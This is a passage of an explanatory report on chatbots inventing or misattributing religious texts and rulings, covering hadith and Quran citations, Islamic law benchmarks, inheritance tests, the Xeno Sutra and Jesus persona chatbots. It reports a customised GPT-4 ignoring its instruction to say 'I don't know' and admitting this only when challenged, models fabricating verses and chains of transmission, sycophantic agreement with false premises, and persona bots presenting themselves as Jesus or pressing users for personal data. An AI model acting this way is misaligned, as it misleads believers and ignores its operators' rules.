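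This also makes the finding that fabrication was rare less reassuring. Akbar and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated if it looked authentic but lacked the information needed to trace it. Such a reference may be real or invented, so their count doesn't measure fabrication directly. Some of the vague citations they counted as incomplete could also be invented.

The questions probably also kept the number of inventions down. Volunteers asked for a hadith about intentions, or what the Prophet said about anger. The chatbots repeatedly answered the first with the very famous report that opens al-Bukhari's collection. Models should find a real hadith more easily on a popular topic than on an obscure one, just as they quote John 3:16 better than Obadiah 16. The conclusion that vague citations are more common than invented ones is therefore plausible for beginners' questions, but it may not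 hold for a student who asks for five hadith on a minor point of trade law.

An answer's sources can also change between devices. In one example, the same question about faith, asked on two phones, produced broadly similar answers, but one cited mostly recognised Islamic websites and hadith collections. The other relied on a mix that included social media and discussion forums.

Chatbots built for Islamic guidance have had trouble too. In the *Journal of Digital Islamicate Research*, Wahid tested five of them on 80 questions about Islamic law. The scoring covered clarity, reasoning, textual evidence and soundness of method, and used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from remembering facts to evaluating and creating. Wahid also judged the answers from the perspectives of two historical approaches to Islamic law, one relying mainly on transmitted reports and the other giving more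 room to legal reasoning.

None of the five Islamic chatbots earned the rating "Trusted Educational Output". Wahid found misattributed verses and hadith, and oversimplified or inconsistent answers. These results suggest that specialising in Islam was not enough to make a chatbot's citations dependable. Missing the rating doesn't mean that all five invented sources, since a chatbot could miss it through shallow reasoning while citing only real texts.

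### Errors in an Islamic library

The Digital Maktaba project uses AI to help catalogue the Arabic-script collections of the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo. Its researchers have recorded errors that ordinary question-and-answer tests would probably miss. *The Illusion of Knowledge* (El Ganadi, 2026) classifies the errors the project encountered with ChatGPT, a customised GPT-4 and other models. Specialists judged the outputs individually, and the cases illustrate types of error, so they don't show how often errors occur.

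ChatGPT also invented the library subject headings "Sīrah in Arabic", "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani". They look sensible because libraries do sort books by language, but Islamic bibliographers do not divide *sira*, the biography of the Prophet, that way. ChatGPT classified works on jihad mainly as military, neglecting the word's meaning as an inner spiritual struggle.

In another test, models had to choose a subject from a fixed list in Arabic and English. One model filed an excerpt that mentioned Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the first four caliphs, under Christians living in Muslim lands. Another output was partly in Chinese and contained a subject that wasn't on the list. Other libraries and search systems may copy mistakes like these from a catalogue record, and researchers may then fail to find the book.

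Amin al-Maktaba, a customised GPT-4, had instructions to answer "I don't know" when it lacked information. El Ganadi reports that it often speculated instead, and in one recorded exchange it acknowledged breaking the rule only after the user objected. The project had a similar experience with Bukhari GPT.

El Ganadi also lists fabricated chains of transmission (isnads) among the recurring failures with classical commentary on the Quran. Commentators such as al-Tabari (d. 923) record several interpretations of a verse and name the people who transmitted each one. Models tend to merge these interpretations into one account, add details that are not in the passage, or credit an interpretation to the wrong person. El Ganadi calls the isnad an "anti-black-box mechanism" because it is meant to let others check where a claim came from. A chain invented by a model looks like this kind of evidence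 but can't be traced to a real source.

An invented hadith combines a familiar opening with unsupported text, and AI-generated images of manuscripts show much the same pattern most clearly. El Ganadi asked image generators for pages of Islamic manuscripts. In 2024, OpenAI's DALL·E made images with many malformed letters, and anyone who read Arabic could see that something was wrong. Google's Gemini Pro made much more convincing pages in March 2026, with stained parchment, ruled lines and notes in the margins. Several had the *basmala*, the formula "In the name of God", written correctly or almost correctly at the top, but the text around it consisted of letter shapes that spelled nothing. The formula appears in countless manuscripts, while the body text differs from one to the next, so the generator had a stable pattern to copy only for the formula.

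### Buddhist, Hindu and Jewish sources

Outside Islam, the evidence of invented texts is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025 the Sanskrit scholar Csaba Dezso asked ChatGPT about criticisms of heaven in literature. In *AI hallucinations*, a message to a mailing list for scholars of India, Dezso (2025) reports that the general answers looked promising but most of the precise references were hallucinated. ChatGPT also made up quotations in Sanskrit. Dezso had accidentally put the wrong author's name in the question. ChatGPT missed the mistake, while Claude caught it but still hallucinated.

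Other scholars on the list reported similar errors. In a message that Uskokov (2025) quotes, Madhav Deshpande says that chatbots gave him irrelevant rules with wrong numbers when he asked about Panini, the ancient author of a Sanskrit grammar with some 4,000 numbered rules. Wujastyk (2023) found an apparently invented book cited in a student's essay, a report on excavations at Adamgarh in central India, with authors, year and publisher. These reports are credible because they come from experts who can recognize a false reference. But they concern literature, grammar and archaeology more than Hindu scripture, and people are more likely to write to a mailing list about a strange answer than about a correct one.

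Clear cases of a chatbot inventing a Buddhist sutta and presenting it as canonical are hard to find. This may be because such inventions are rare, or because few people do the work of proving one. Some of the concern is about other errors. In the thread *Anything to say about AI* on the forum of SuttaCentral, a website that publishes early Buddhist texts, a contributor set out to compare three chatbots' summaries of part of the *Milindapañha*, a dialogue between a king and a monk, and worried about what the summaries left out.

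Talmudic citations also look easy to invent. A reference such as Berakhot 5a consists of a tractate, a leaf and a side, so a model can easily attach an invented quotation to a page that exists. Anyone checking the quotation then has to read a dense page of Hebrew and Aramaic to confirm that it isn't there. This is an untested prediction, based on how models work and how the Talmud is laid out.

### The Xeno Sutra

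The best-documented Buddhist text from a chatbot involved no deception. In April 2025 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had a conversation of about 13,700 words with OpenAI's o3 model. It began with the philosophy of consciousness and moved to role play about the model meeting Maitreya, the Buddha of the future. Shanahan then asked it to recite a "Xeno Sutra" that no living human could fully understand. He generated four versions and chose the one with the most striking imagery.

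The result has twelve short verses, which mix Buddhist ideas with physics, computing and an Egyptian hieroglyph. Shanahan, Das and Thurman (2025), in *The Xeno Sutra*, interpret it at length as a poem about emptiness, the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently of other things. For example, they read its four notes, each containing the other three, as an image of things that cannot exist apart. They also searched the internet for 27 of its unusual phrases and found no match for 21. The lack of matches would be grounds for suspicion in an alleged hadith, but here it is evidence of originality because nobody claims that the text is old.

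Shanahan and colleagues call the Xeno Sutra fiction and ask whether it could still have meaning and value for Buddhists. Their argument starts from the history of the canon. Modern scholars and practitioners widely accept that many sutras were written long after the Buddha's death. Buddhists have therefore found value in texts whose literal claim to record the Buddha's words is doubtful.

Shanahan and colleagues then turn to *terma*, or "treasures", teachings that Tibetan Buddhists believe were hidden until people called *tertöns* discovered them or received them in revelations. Their example is the *Five Treatises* of Asanga, a fourth-century Indian philosopher, which Maitreya revealed to him in a vision, according to Tibetan tradition. They take the treasure tradition as evidence that Buddhism can accept new teachings and adapt to new times, including the age of AI. They also cite a sutra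 in which the Buddha never speaks after his awakening, yet everyone hears the teaching in a form suited to them. If the teaching doesn't depend on particular words, a new text might express it too.

The argument that a Buddhist may learn from a machine's poem is reasonable, but the treasure tradition supports it less than it seems to. Tibetans traditionally trace most treasures to Padmasambhava, an eighth-century master who is said to have hidden them for later generations. Other teachers examined the discoverers and their claims, and critics accused some of forgery. A treasure therefore needs a believable origin, which the Xeno Sutra lacks. The example of Asanga is awkward too. The tradition valued the *Five Treatises* as revealed texts, but the Tibetan canon still places them among the commentaries and not among the words of the Buddha.

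Bodhipaksa (2017), in *Real Buddha Quotes About Fake Buddha Quotes*, cites an early scripture, the Abhasita Sutta, in which the Buddha says that people slander him if they credit him with things he did not say or deny things he did say. Shanahan and colleagues avoid the first kind of slander by labelling their Xeno Sutra as fiction. But the text begins "Thus have I heard", and anyone can copy it without the label.

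Another objection is that the meaning may come mostly from the readers. Three learned people, including Robert Thurman, a well-known scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, worked hard on a poem chosen from four versions. They did not test whether Buddhists who didn't know its origin would value it, or whether they themselves could find as much in the other three versions. A writer in Tricycle, an American Buddhist magazine, was less patient with a forty-line poem about suffering that ChatGPT had written in the style of Shantideva and Milton, and gave up after eight lines. Shanahan and colleagues reply that they claim only that meaning can be found in the text, and take no position on where it comes from. That is a much weaker claim, since people can find meaning in almost anything they study closely enough.

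Shanahan, who discloses that he works part-time for Google, and his co-authors are more cautious about value than about meaning. They compare this use of AI to "a potent, mind-altering drug" that can do harm as well as good. Models tend to please their users, so a chatbot may agree with someone who wants to be a god's chosen messenger. Shanahan and his co-authors advise regular "reality checks" with friends, family or human teachers.

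### Forgeries and false quotations made by people

People invented sacred sayings for centuries before chatbots did, often for pious reasons. Nuh ibn Abi Maryam, an eighth-century judge, reportedly admitted to forging hadith about the merits of each chapter of the Quran. He thought people were spending too much time on law and history, and he wanted to bring them back to scripture. Others forged hadith to support a political party or, like Ghiyath, to please a ruler.

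Yılmaz calls fabrication by models "digital *ihtira*" (digital invention) and contrasts its lack of intent with the deliberate forgeries of the past. This difference matters more for assigning blame than for detecting fabrications. Hadith critics also rejected reports from honest people with poor memories, so they did not need to prove that someone had lied. Anyone who applies their tests can reject a chatbot's made-up chain of narrators as they would a forger's.

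Social media then made false quotations much easier to spread. Yılmaz cites Recep Emin Gül's 2016 study of hadith on Facebook and Twitter, published six years before ChatGPT. Buddhists had the same problem. Bodhipaksa, a Buddhist teacher who runs a website about fake Buddha quotes, describes in Tricycle how they arise. Some are the words of modern Buddhist authors that people credited to the Buddha, often by accident. Others come from anonymous or little-known writers, and somebody added the Buddha's name to give them weight. A third kind comes from translations of real scripture that are so loose they change the meaning. His example is "We are what we think", the opening of a popular English version of the *Dhammapada*. In a more literal translation, the line is that mind comes before all mental states.

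Readers can often recognize these quotations by their style. In an interview with Tricycle, Bodhipaksa says a line that begins "Ennui has made more gamblers than avarice" is too literary for the early scriptures, which tend to be clunky and repetitive. The line comes from the nineteenth-century English writer Charles Caleb Colton. Style is less useful for detecting an invented sutta, because a model can imitate the repetitive style of the scriptures as easily as a modern one.

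The early scriptures also contain a more formal test, which Bodhipaksa discusses in Tricycle. The Buddha tells his monks to compare any saying attributed to him with the discourses and the monastic rules, and to reject it if it doesn't fit. This test works well against a quotation about gamblers and ennui, but less well against a chatbot's inventions, which are likely to agree with Buddhist doctrine because the model learned from Buddhist texts.

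Thousands of people share the same false quotations on social media, so Bodhipaksa can trace a quotation once and publish the answer for everyone who sees it later. Muslims have long made lists of false sayings too, such as *100 Fabricated Hadith*, which was online by 2011. But a chatbot can give each user a different invented saying, and most of these will never appear on any list.

Chatbots can also repeat the old mistakes, because the web pages that models learn from and search contain them. Even a correction can spread the error. When Bodhipaksa quoted some fake sayings about friendship to debunk them, Google showed the fakes in its search result for the page. He had to replace them with a picture of the text, as he explains in Wildmind's *10+ Genuine Buddha quotes on friendship*.

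## Inventing rulings and accepting false premises

Many people ask chatbots what religious law requires. The answer can be wrong even if every verse and hadith in it is genuine. In tests of models from 2025 and early 2026, the best model correctly answered between about two-thirds and just over nine-tenths of the questions on Islamic law, depending on the test. The weakest got fewer than a third right on one test, and some models made up verses of the Quran to support their answers.

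### How jurists derive a ruling

Jurists start from a text. In one well-known hadith, the Prophet tells a trader not to sell what he does not have. They then look for the *illa*, the reason for the rule. Here it is usually *gharar*, excessive uncertainty, because a seller who doesn't own the goods may be unable to deliver them. They then extend the rule by analogy (*qiyas*) to new cases where the same reason applies. Suppose someone sells a particular car that they plan to buy from a dealer next week. The dealer could sell it to somebody else first, so the sale is invalid.

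Islamic law makes an exception for *salam*, a contract in which the buyer pays in full now for goods delivered later. Because this resembles the sale that the hadith forbids, jurists attach strict conditions to it, and the schools of law disagree about some of them. Hanafi jurists require the goods to be on the market from the day of the contract until delivery. The other three main Sunni schools require only that they be available when delivery is due. If a farmer takes payment in March for fresh grapes due in August, in a town where nobody sells grapes before summer, only the Hanafi school considers the contract invalid.

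A model can go wrong at any of these steps. It can invent a condition, present a Hanafi condition as a Maliki one, or merge the schools' lists into one that no school accepts. It can also get the rule right but support it with a verse that doesn't exist. Someone who checks the rule in a law book will find it correct, and may then trust the verse too.

### A test across seven schools

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Islamic law. A specialist in the subject read 38 law books, the oldest from the eighth century, and wrote 271 questions and answers from them. The books come from seven schools: the four main Sunni ones, the much smaller Zahiri school, and the Zaydi and Twelver schools of Shia Islam. The team expanded the set to 749 questions, using 31 as worked examples and the other 718 for the test. The questions are in English and cover subjects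 such as contracts, marriage, property, crime and finance. The models had to answer without searching.

OpenAI's o3 model compared each answer with the specialist's and marked it correct, partially correct, incorrect or a refusal. To check o3's marking, two experts in Islamic law separately marked 140 answers from the more difficult tasks without seeing its marks. Elmahjub and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 between the two experts, and 0.78 and 0.84 between o3 and each of them. The model was therefore about as consistent as a human expert. But o3 and the experts used the same answer key, so their agreement can't show that the key was right.

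GPT-5 did best, with an average of 67.65% across the 13 tasks. These are its results when the prompt included worked examples:

| Difficulty for a human scholar | Task | Questions | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Name a book's school | 49 | 92% |
| Low | Name its author | 48 | 83% |
| Low | Name its century | 49 | 82% |
| Low | Say whether it covers a topic | 267 | 94% |
| Low | Say which other jurists the author cites | 83 | 47% |
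| Low | Restate a rule from a legal code | 13 | 62% |
| Moderate | List the conditions of a ruling | 34 | 47% |
| Moderate | Distinguish two similar rules | 21 | 57% |
| Moderate | Explain provisions of a legal code | 57 | 58% |
| High | Explain the reason for a ruling | 63 | 78% |
| High | Apply a rule to a new case | 12 | 50% |
| High | Compare schools | 5 | 60% |
| High | Match a case to a legal maxim | 17 | 71% |

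Elmahjub and colleagues reported that GPT-5 had the most correct answers and a hallucination rate of 21.25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, 19.18%, but slightly fewer correct answers, 65.63%. Among the weakest models, Llama 3.1 8B got only 31% right, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b hallucinated in 59% of its answers.

All these averages give each task equal weight, so the five questions comparing schools count as much as the 267 about whether a book covers a topic. GPT-5 got 553 of the 718 questions right, so counting every question equally gives it a score of 77% and lowers its hallucination rate to about 17%. Its official score was only 2 points above Claude's, and one more correct answer in the comparison of schools would have raised it by 1.5 points.

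Neither hallucination rate measures how often a model invented a ruling. The benchmark defines every incorrect answer as a hallucination, even if the model only named the wrong century for a book. The published results don't always follow this definition. For the 17 questions about maxims, they list four incorrect answers from GPT-5 but only one hallucination.

The questions also differ from most that people ask chatbots. The team preferred books that are less common online, so that models were less likely to have memorised them, and left out most books that are only about ritual. Many questions are about what an author says on a particular page. The results are therefore a good warning to a student who wants to know what a medieval jurist wrote, but they don't give an error rate for someone who asks how to make up a missed fast.

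### Why lists of conditions were harder than legal reasoning

GPT-5 averaged 76% on the tasks that are easiest for human scholars, 54% on the moderate ones and 65% on the hardest. Elmahjub and colleagues attribute the lower score on the moderate tasks to the need for exact knowledge. Many books and websites explain, in different words, why Islamic law forbids excessive uncertainty, so a model can give a sound explanation without having learned any particular text. But if it hasn't learned a jurist's list of conditions, it can't work the list out that way and produces conditions that merely sound plausible. The need for exact knowledge may also explain why no model scored above 47% on naming the jurists an author cites, which is supposedly one of the easy tasks.

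The marking scheme probably exaggerates the difference, because a long list, like a long verse, is less likely to be entirely right. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each item right, it would get a list of six conditions entirely right 53% of the time and a list of two reasons 81% of the time.

The benchmark's main example of the problem is also doubtful. It compares two answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the *Mukhtasar al-Quduri*, an eleventh-century Hanafi manual. Claude correctly explained why jurists forbid exchanging one debt for another. But its list of the conditions for *salam* set by Abu Hanifa, the school's founder, included the availability of the goods and a named place of delivery. The answer key has neither, so the judge marked both as hallucinations.

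Both are real Hanafi requirements. The *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi work, requires the goods to be available from the contract until delivery, and the contract to name a place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport. The key therefore seems to be incomplete, and the judge may have penalised Claude for stating the law correctly. The judge counted the extra conditions as inventions but accepted the extra reasons Claude gave for the debt rule, which were also missing from the key.

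Other tests have similar trouble with questions that have more than one good answer. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (Ziani, 2026) describes a question about which verse of the Quran makes fasting obligatory. The answer key gives 2:183, which says God has prescribed fasting. A model answered 2:185, which tells believers to fast in Ramadan, and the dataset labelled this a hallucination.

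Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average score on Islamic law across the nine models by only about 0.1 points. According to the abstract, only two models gained more than one point, but in the published scores four did, and three others lost more than one. This supports the view that the models lacked knowledge, since examples of how to set out an answer can't teach a model a list it has never seen.

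### Questions with a false premise

Some questions contain a false premise, a wrong assumption that a scholar would correct before answering. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 such questions among the 718. In one, the premise is that a marriage contract is valid only if four free, adult, sane Muslim men witness it, and the question is what happens if only three are present. The law book requires two such men, or one man and two women, so three men are more than enough. A model that accepts the premise could tell a couple that their valid marriage is void.

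| Model | Accepted false premises, no examples | Accepted false premises, with examples | Overall score, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 8% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 8% | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 18% | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 25% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 47% | 49% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 61% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 73% | 31% |
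| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 86% | 33% |

According to the abstract, six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises. In the detailed results, five did so with worked examples in the prompt and four without. The abstract's figure for the worst rate, 86.27%, is correct.

Only six of the 51 questions contain a false rule, like the one about witnesses. The other 45 name the wrong school, author or century for a book. One asks what makes the *Bada'i al-Sana'i*, a Hanafi work, typical of the Maliki school. A model could fail most of these because it has little information about medieval books, so the results are weaker evidence of how models respond when a user is mistaken about the law itself.

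Worked examples raised the average rate of accepting false premises from 37.25% to 40.74%, or 16 more acceptances in 459 answers. Five models accepted more false premises, three accepted fewer and one stayed the same. Grok-4 alone accepted seven more. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that examples encourage models to copy a pattern instead of questioning what the user says. This is plausible, especially if most of the examples had sound premises, but a change this small and uneven is weak evidence for it.

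The models that accepted more false premises also tended to have lower overall scores. Elmahjub and colleagues report a correlation of −0.87, where −1 would put every model exactly on a downward-sloping straight line. The estimate is rough because there were only nine models, but even with a standard 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to −0.97, it is good evidence that the two weaknesses were linked in these models.

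The correlation can't show that one weakness caused the other. All four commercial models accepted few false premises and scored above 60%, while all five open models accepted many and scored below 55%. The two groups probably differ in size, training data and much else, any of which could explain both results. Part of the correlation is also built in, because the false-premise questions make up about 8% of the overall score. The correlation also doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will score. For example, DeepSeek R1 accepted more false premises than Llama 4 Maverick but had a higher overall score.

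### Giving the ruling of the wrong school

IslamicMMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark that also tests knowledge of the Quran, has 3,200 scored questions on law, all from one modern encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. Abdelaal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.1% correctly, GPT-5 83.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 72.7% and GPT-3.5 45.2%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

These scores are higher than those on Elmahjub's benchmark partly because the models only had to pick out the right answer. The hadith questions, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0%, also only required picking out the right answer. Some of them ask whether a hadith is authentic, good, weak or fabricated, but the "fabricated" examples are lines of Arabic poetry. A real forgery imitates the Prophet's way of speaking, so it should be much harder to recognise.

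One common error in the law questions was to give the ruling of a different school from the one in the question. For example, the schools disagree about whether men must say the five daily prayers in a group. The Shafi'i school considers this a communal duty, met if enough people do it, while the Maliki school only recommends it and the Hanbali school requires it of each man. A Maliki who received the Hanbali answer might think he had sinned by praying at home. Some schools may also be better represented in models' training data. In FiqhQA, an earlier set of questions about worship, GPT-4o got 56% of the Hanafi questions right but only 37% of the Maliki ones.

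Language models also credited rulings to the wrong school when they drafted questions for IslamicMMLU. A professor at Al-Azhar University in Cairo checked a sample of 213 questions and rejected three, two of them for this error.

Another 800 questions don't name a school, and each of the four options is the correct ruling of one school. A model with no preference would choose each school about 25% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash came close to this, but GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6% of the time. Abdelaal and colleagues say that only Claude Opus 4.5 still showed a statistically significant preference after they corrected for testing 26 models. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's figure, which would be very unlikely to occur by chance over 800 answers.

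The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't explain that the schools differ or set out all four views, as a chatbot can in an ordinary conversation. The questions therefore show which school a model leans towards when it gives only one answer. A user who gets that answer may not know that there are others.

### Invented verses in inheritance cases

Inheritance is the part of Islamic law that researchers have tested most closely, because most cases have one exact answer. Jurists first work out which relatives inherit, since a close relative can exclude a more distant one. A son, for example, excludes the dead person's brothers. They then assign fixed fractions of the estate, which sometimes add up to more than the whole. If a man leaves a wife, a father, a mother and four daughters, the fractions are:

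1/8 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 27/24

The shares come to 27 parts, but the estate has only 24. Jurists solve this by dividing the estate into 27 parts, a step called *awl*. The wife keeps her three parts, so she gets 3/27, or 1/9, and everyone else's share shrinks in the same proportion. A mistake about who inherits usually makes all the resulting shares wrong.

In 2025 a research competition, which Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *QIAS 2025*, describe, set multiple-choice questions on such cases. Forty-four teams took part in its first phase and 18 reached the final. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports how seven models did on 1,000 of the questions, each with six options:

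| Model | Beginner questions | Advanced questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.4% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 91.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 86.8% | 61.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 | 57.8% | 39.8% | 48.8% |
| Fanar | 60.4% | 35.8% | 48.1% |
| Mistral Saba | 58.6% | 30.4% | 44.5% |
| ALLaM | 58.0% | 27.8% | 42.9% |

Fanar, Mistral Saba and ALLaM are designed mainly for Arabic, but strong Arabic didn't make up for weaker reasoning. The top two models both reason step by step before answering. Gemini may have had a small advantage because the organisers used another version of Gemini 2.5 to turn published fatwas into the questions. Four experts then reviewed the questions.

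The models also had to justify their answers, and some invented scripture to do it. One question concerned a woman who died leaving a husband, two sons and two daughters. The Quran gives the husband a quarter in this case, but Llama 3 gave him half. It cited an invented verse, numbered 4:32, which said that women have a quarter of what they earned. The real 4:32 says that men and women each have a share of what they have earned. The "quarter" may come from 4:12, which sets the shares of husbands and wives. If so, Llama 3 combined two verses much as it combined two translations of John 3:16.

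*Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* reports that such inventions were frequent among the open models but gives no count. Fanar, for example, produced a ruling that a mother inherits nothing if her dead child left a son, and gave false wording for Quran 4:11 as proof. The actual verse grants her a sixth.

Multiple-choice scores count a correct answer as a success even when its justification is wrong. Experts read the reasoning behind 40 correct answers and found mistakes in 27.5% of ALLaM's justifications, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of Llama 3's. In one case, Llama 3 correctly said that a full brother inherits what remains after the fixed shares, but cited as proof a hadith in which the Prophet supposedly says that the full brother inherits the inheritance of the full brother. The hadith doesn't exist, and even a real hadith with that wording wouldn't prove the ruling.

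When Gemini answered correctly, its reasoning was consistently sound. Its mistakes were subtler. For example, when asked for the Maliki rule on the share of an intersex heir whose sex jurists can't determine, it gave the Shafi'i school's reasoning. On questions where jurists disagree, all the models gave only the majority view.

A later test, *MAWARITH* (Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues, 2026), required six models to show every step in 500 inheritance cases. It scored the choice of heirs, their initial shares, any adjustment such as *awl*, and the final division. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90%, and none of the other five reached 44%. The weaker models often gave shares to relatives who should have received nothing, such as the brothers and uncles of a man who had left a son.

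As published, the scoring rule was lenient about amounts and accepted any share that was off by up to a tenth of the estate. The wife who should receive 1/9 could get 1/5, nearly twice as much, and the answer would still count as correct. The scoring was stricter about the heirs, and Gemini got all of them right in 390 of the 500 cases (78%). In the other 110, a family relying on it would have started with the wrong heirs or the wrong number of them.

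For ordinary cases, a family has a better option in an online inheritance calculator, which follows fixed rules once someone has entered the relatives. The correct answers in this test came from one. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026) describes an entry in the 2026 competition in which a language model works out the case using retrieved examples, and ordinary software then checks its output. Combining several models may help less. *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases* (AlDahoul, 2025) reports that a vote among three models scored 92.7% in the 2025 competition, about what o3 scored alone on a different set of the competition's questions.

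Every model scored in these inheritance tests dates from 2025 or earlier. The newest results on Islamic law in general, from IslamicMMLU, are from March 2026, and the leading companies have since released stronger models. Because o3 and Gemini 2.5 were already correct about nine times in ten, today's best models probably make few mistakes in standard cases. But the small open models that invented verses are still available, and anyone can build a religious chatbot on them.

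### Jewish law and canon law

No comparable test seems to exist for Jewish law or for canon law, the internal law of the Catholic Church. The closest is *FaithfulBench* (2026), which examines whether a chatbot's advice fits the user's professed faith. It includes 76 Catholic scenarios, each tied to a numbered paragraph of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching. The Code of Canon Law is only one of several background sources for judging the advice's tone and content, so a model could do well without being able to state what any canon requires.

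Models did badly when asked which earlier jurists an Islamic author cites, and such tests may well find that they have the same difficulty with a rabbi's responsum. Jewish law is like fiqh, with rulings spread over centuries of responsa that cite and dispute one another. The Code of Canon Law for the Latin Church, by contrast, is a single book of 1,752 numbered canons, so a reader could find out in a minute whether a chatbot had invented one.

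## Why an invented passage is believed

A reader can check a numbered canon in a minute, but only someone who doubts the answer is likely to look. Chatbots may prevent that doubt because they imitate the style of scripture, give exact references, sometimes carry a religious name, talk to people in private and tend to agree with them. Researchers have measured how a few of these traits affect trust, mostly outside religion. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people verify the religious citations a chatbot gives them, or whether they trust a religious chatbot more than a general one.

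### Style, references, agreement and privacy

The claim that style and references mislead people is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. In a book or a sermon, a chapter and verse number usually means that somebody looked the passage up. A chatbot's reference doesn't give that assurance, so people who are used to trusting passages with references can't rely on that habit with a chatbot.

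A chatbot's correct answers can make its invented ones more believable. People testing a chatbot will probably ask for a famous verse they already know, such as John 3:16. If it gets that right, they may trust it on an obscure one such as Obadiah 16, where models do much worse. Noreen Herzfeld, a professor of theology and computer science, warns in Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* that people who believe invented passages come from the Quran or the New Testament "could be severely misled".

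An authoritative tone may matter less than critics assume. In a charity-donation experiment with 360 participants, *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that people trusted authoritative chatbots no more than submissive ones, and rated the submissive ones as slightly more benevolent. People may respond differently to a chatbot that quotes a holy book, because they expect scripture to sound authoritative.

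There is better evidence on whether agreement affects people's trust in a chatbot. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, 2026) compared chatbots that supported people's opinions, opposed them or stayed balanced. Average trust scores were 5.17 for the supportive chatbot, 4.56 for the opposing one and 5.49 for the balanced one. People trusted a chatbot less when it argued against them, but there is no sign that they trusted a supportive chatbot more than a balanced one. The topics weren't religious.

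An invented passage could be easier to believe when it agrees with the reader. Someone who wants scripture to support them in a family quarrel has little reason to check a verse that does, and models that accept false premises are more likely to supply one.

Privacy is a large part of the appeal. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old daughter died in a car crash. A well-known guru told her mother that karma had caused the death. The family then turned to ChatGPT, which the mother's sister found easier because it "is not judging you". They have since found a compassionate guru, but he has limited time, and a chatbot is always available.

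An invented verse is more likely to go unnoticed when someone asks a chatbot in private, because nobody else hears the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who hears the verse has a 5% chance of noticing that it is invented, independently of everyone else. If a preacher reads it to 100 people, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 99% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). For someone alone with a chatbot, the chance is only 5%.

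### Five chatbots that speak as Jesus

Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, put six questions to five chatbots that play Jesus. Verhoef's *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots’ challenge for theology* gives their replies:

| Chatbot | Developer | Who it said it was | Whether hell exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Jesus | SupremeChaos | Jesus Christ, the son of God | Yes, a place of eternal torment |
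| Virtual Jesus | AllStars Productions | Jesus Christ, the Son of God | Yes, eternal separation from God |
| Jesus AI | Mike Furman | Jesus, son of God | Yes, for those who reject God's love |
| Text with Jesus | Catloaf Software | Jesus Christ | A "heavy topic"; God wants all people to come to Him |
| Ask Jesus | WeBible, known in South Korea as Chowon | "A humble vessel" | A cautious reply about a question people have asked through the ages |

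Some services disclose on their web pages that they are software, but not in conversation. The page for AI Jesus describes an AI version of Jesus that knows it is an AI, but the chatbot's greeting includes "It is I, Jesus Christ". Text With Jesus has a disclaimer at the end of its page saying that it offers no actual divine insights. In June 2026 its developer announced voicemail-style messages from biblical figures (*Text With Jesus launches voicemail-style audio responses from biblical figures*, 2026). Someone listening to one of these messages may not be thinking about the disclaimer on the website.

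Verhoef found no church behind any of the five chatbots, and all of them carried advertising. He argues that companies that earn money from attention will gradually adjust their chatbots towards whatever theology is most popular. This is a reasonable worry, but his results don't yet support it. Three of the chatbots said plainly that hell exists, and one of them promised eternal torment, which is not obviously a popular answer. Someone would have to repeat the questions over several years to detect such a shift.

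He also attributes the different answers on hell to different data sources and training. The differences could equally come from the developers' instructions or from chance. The study is good evidence of how these products present themselves, but it does not measure how often they invent scripture, because he asked about doctrine rather than for Bible verses.

Churches also make persona chatbots, but a church's involvement doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will behave well. In Open Forum's *Godbots* (2026), a researcher asked "Apostle Stephen", a chatbot from the Redeemed Christian Church of God, about the church's congregations in Coventry. The chatbot requested a name, email address and phone number, and kept insisting after the researcher declined.

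### Chatbots named after a scripture

Raihan Khan, a 20-year-old student in Kolkata, launched QuranGPT on the first day of Ramadan in 2023. So many people used it that it crashed within seven hours, and hundreds of thousands have used it since, according to Scientific American. During an update, Khan briefly saw some of the questions. One man asked how to respond after catching his wife cheating, and another user asked, "Can I beat my wife?" The chatbot recommended discussion and nonviolence both times. People might be ashamed to ask an imam these questions, so an invented verse in the answer could do serious harm, and the person who received it might never show it to anyone.

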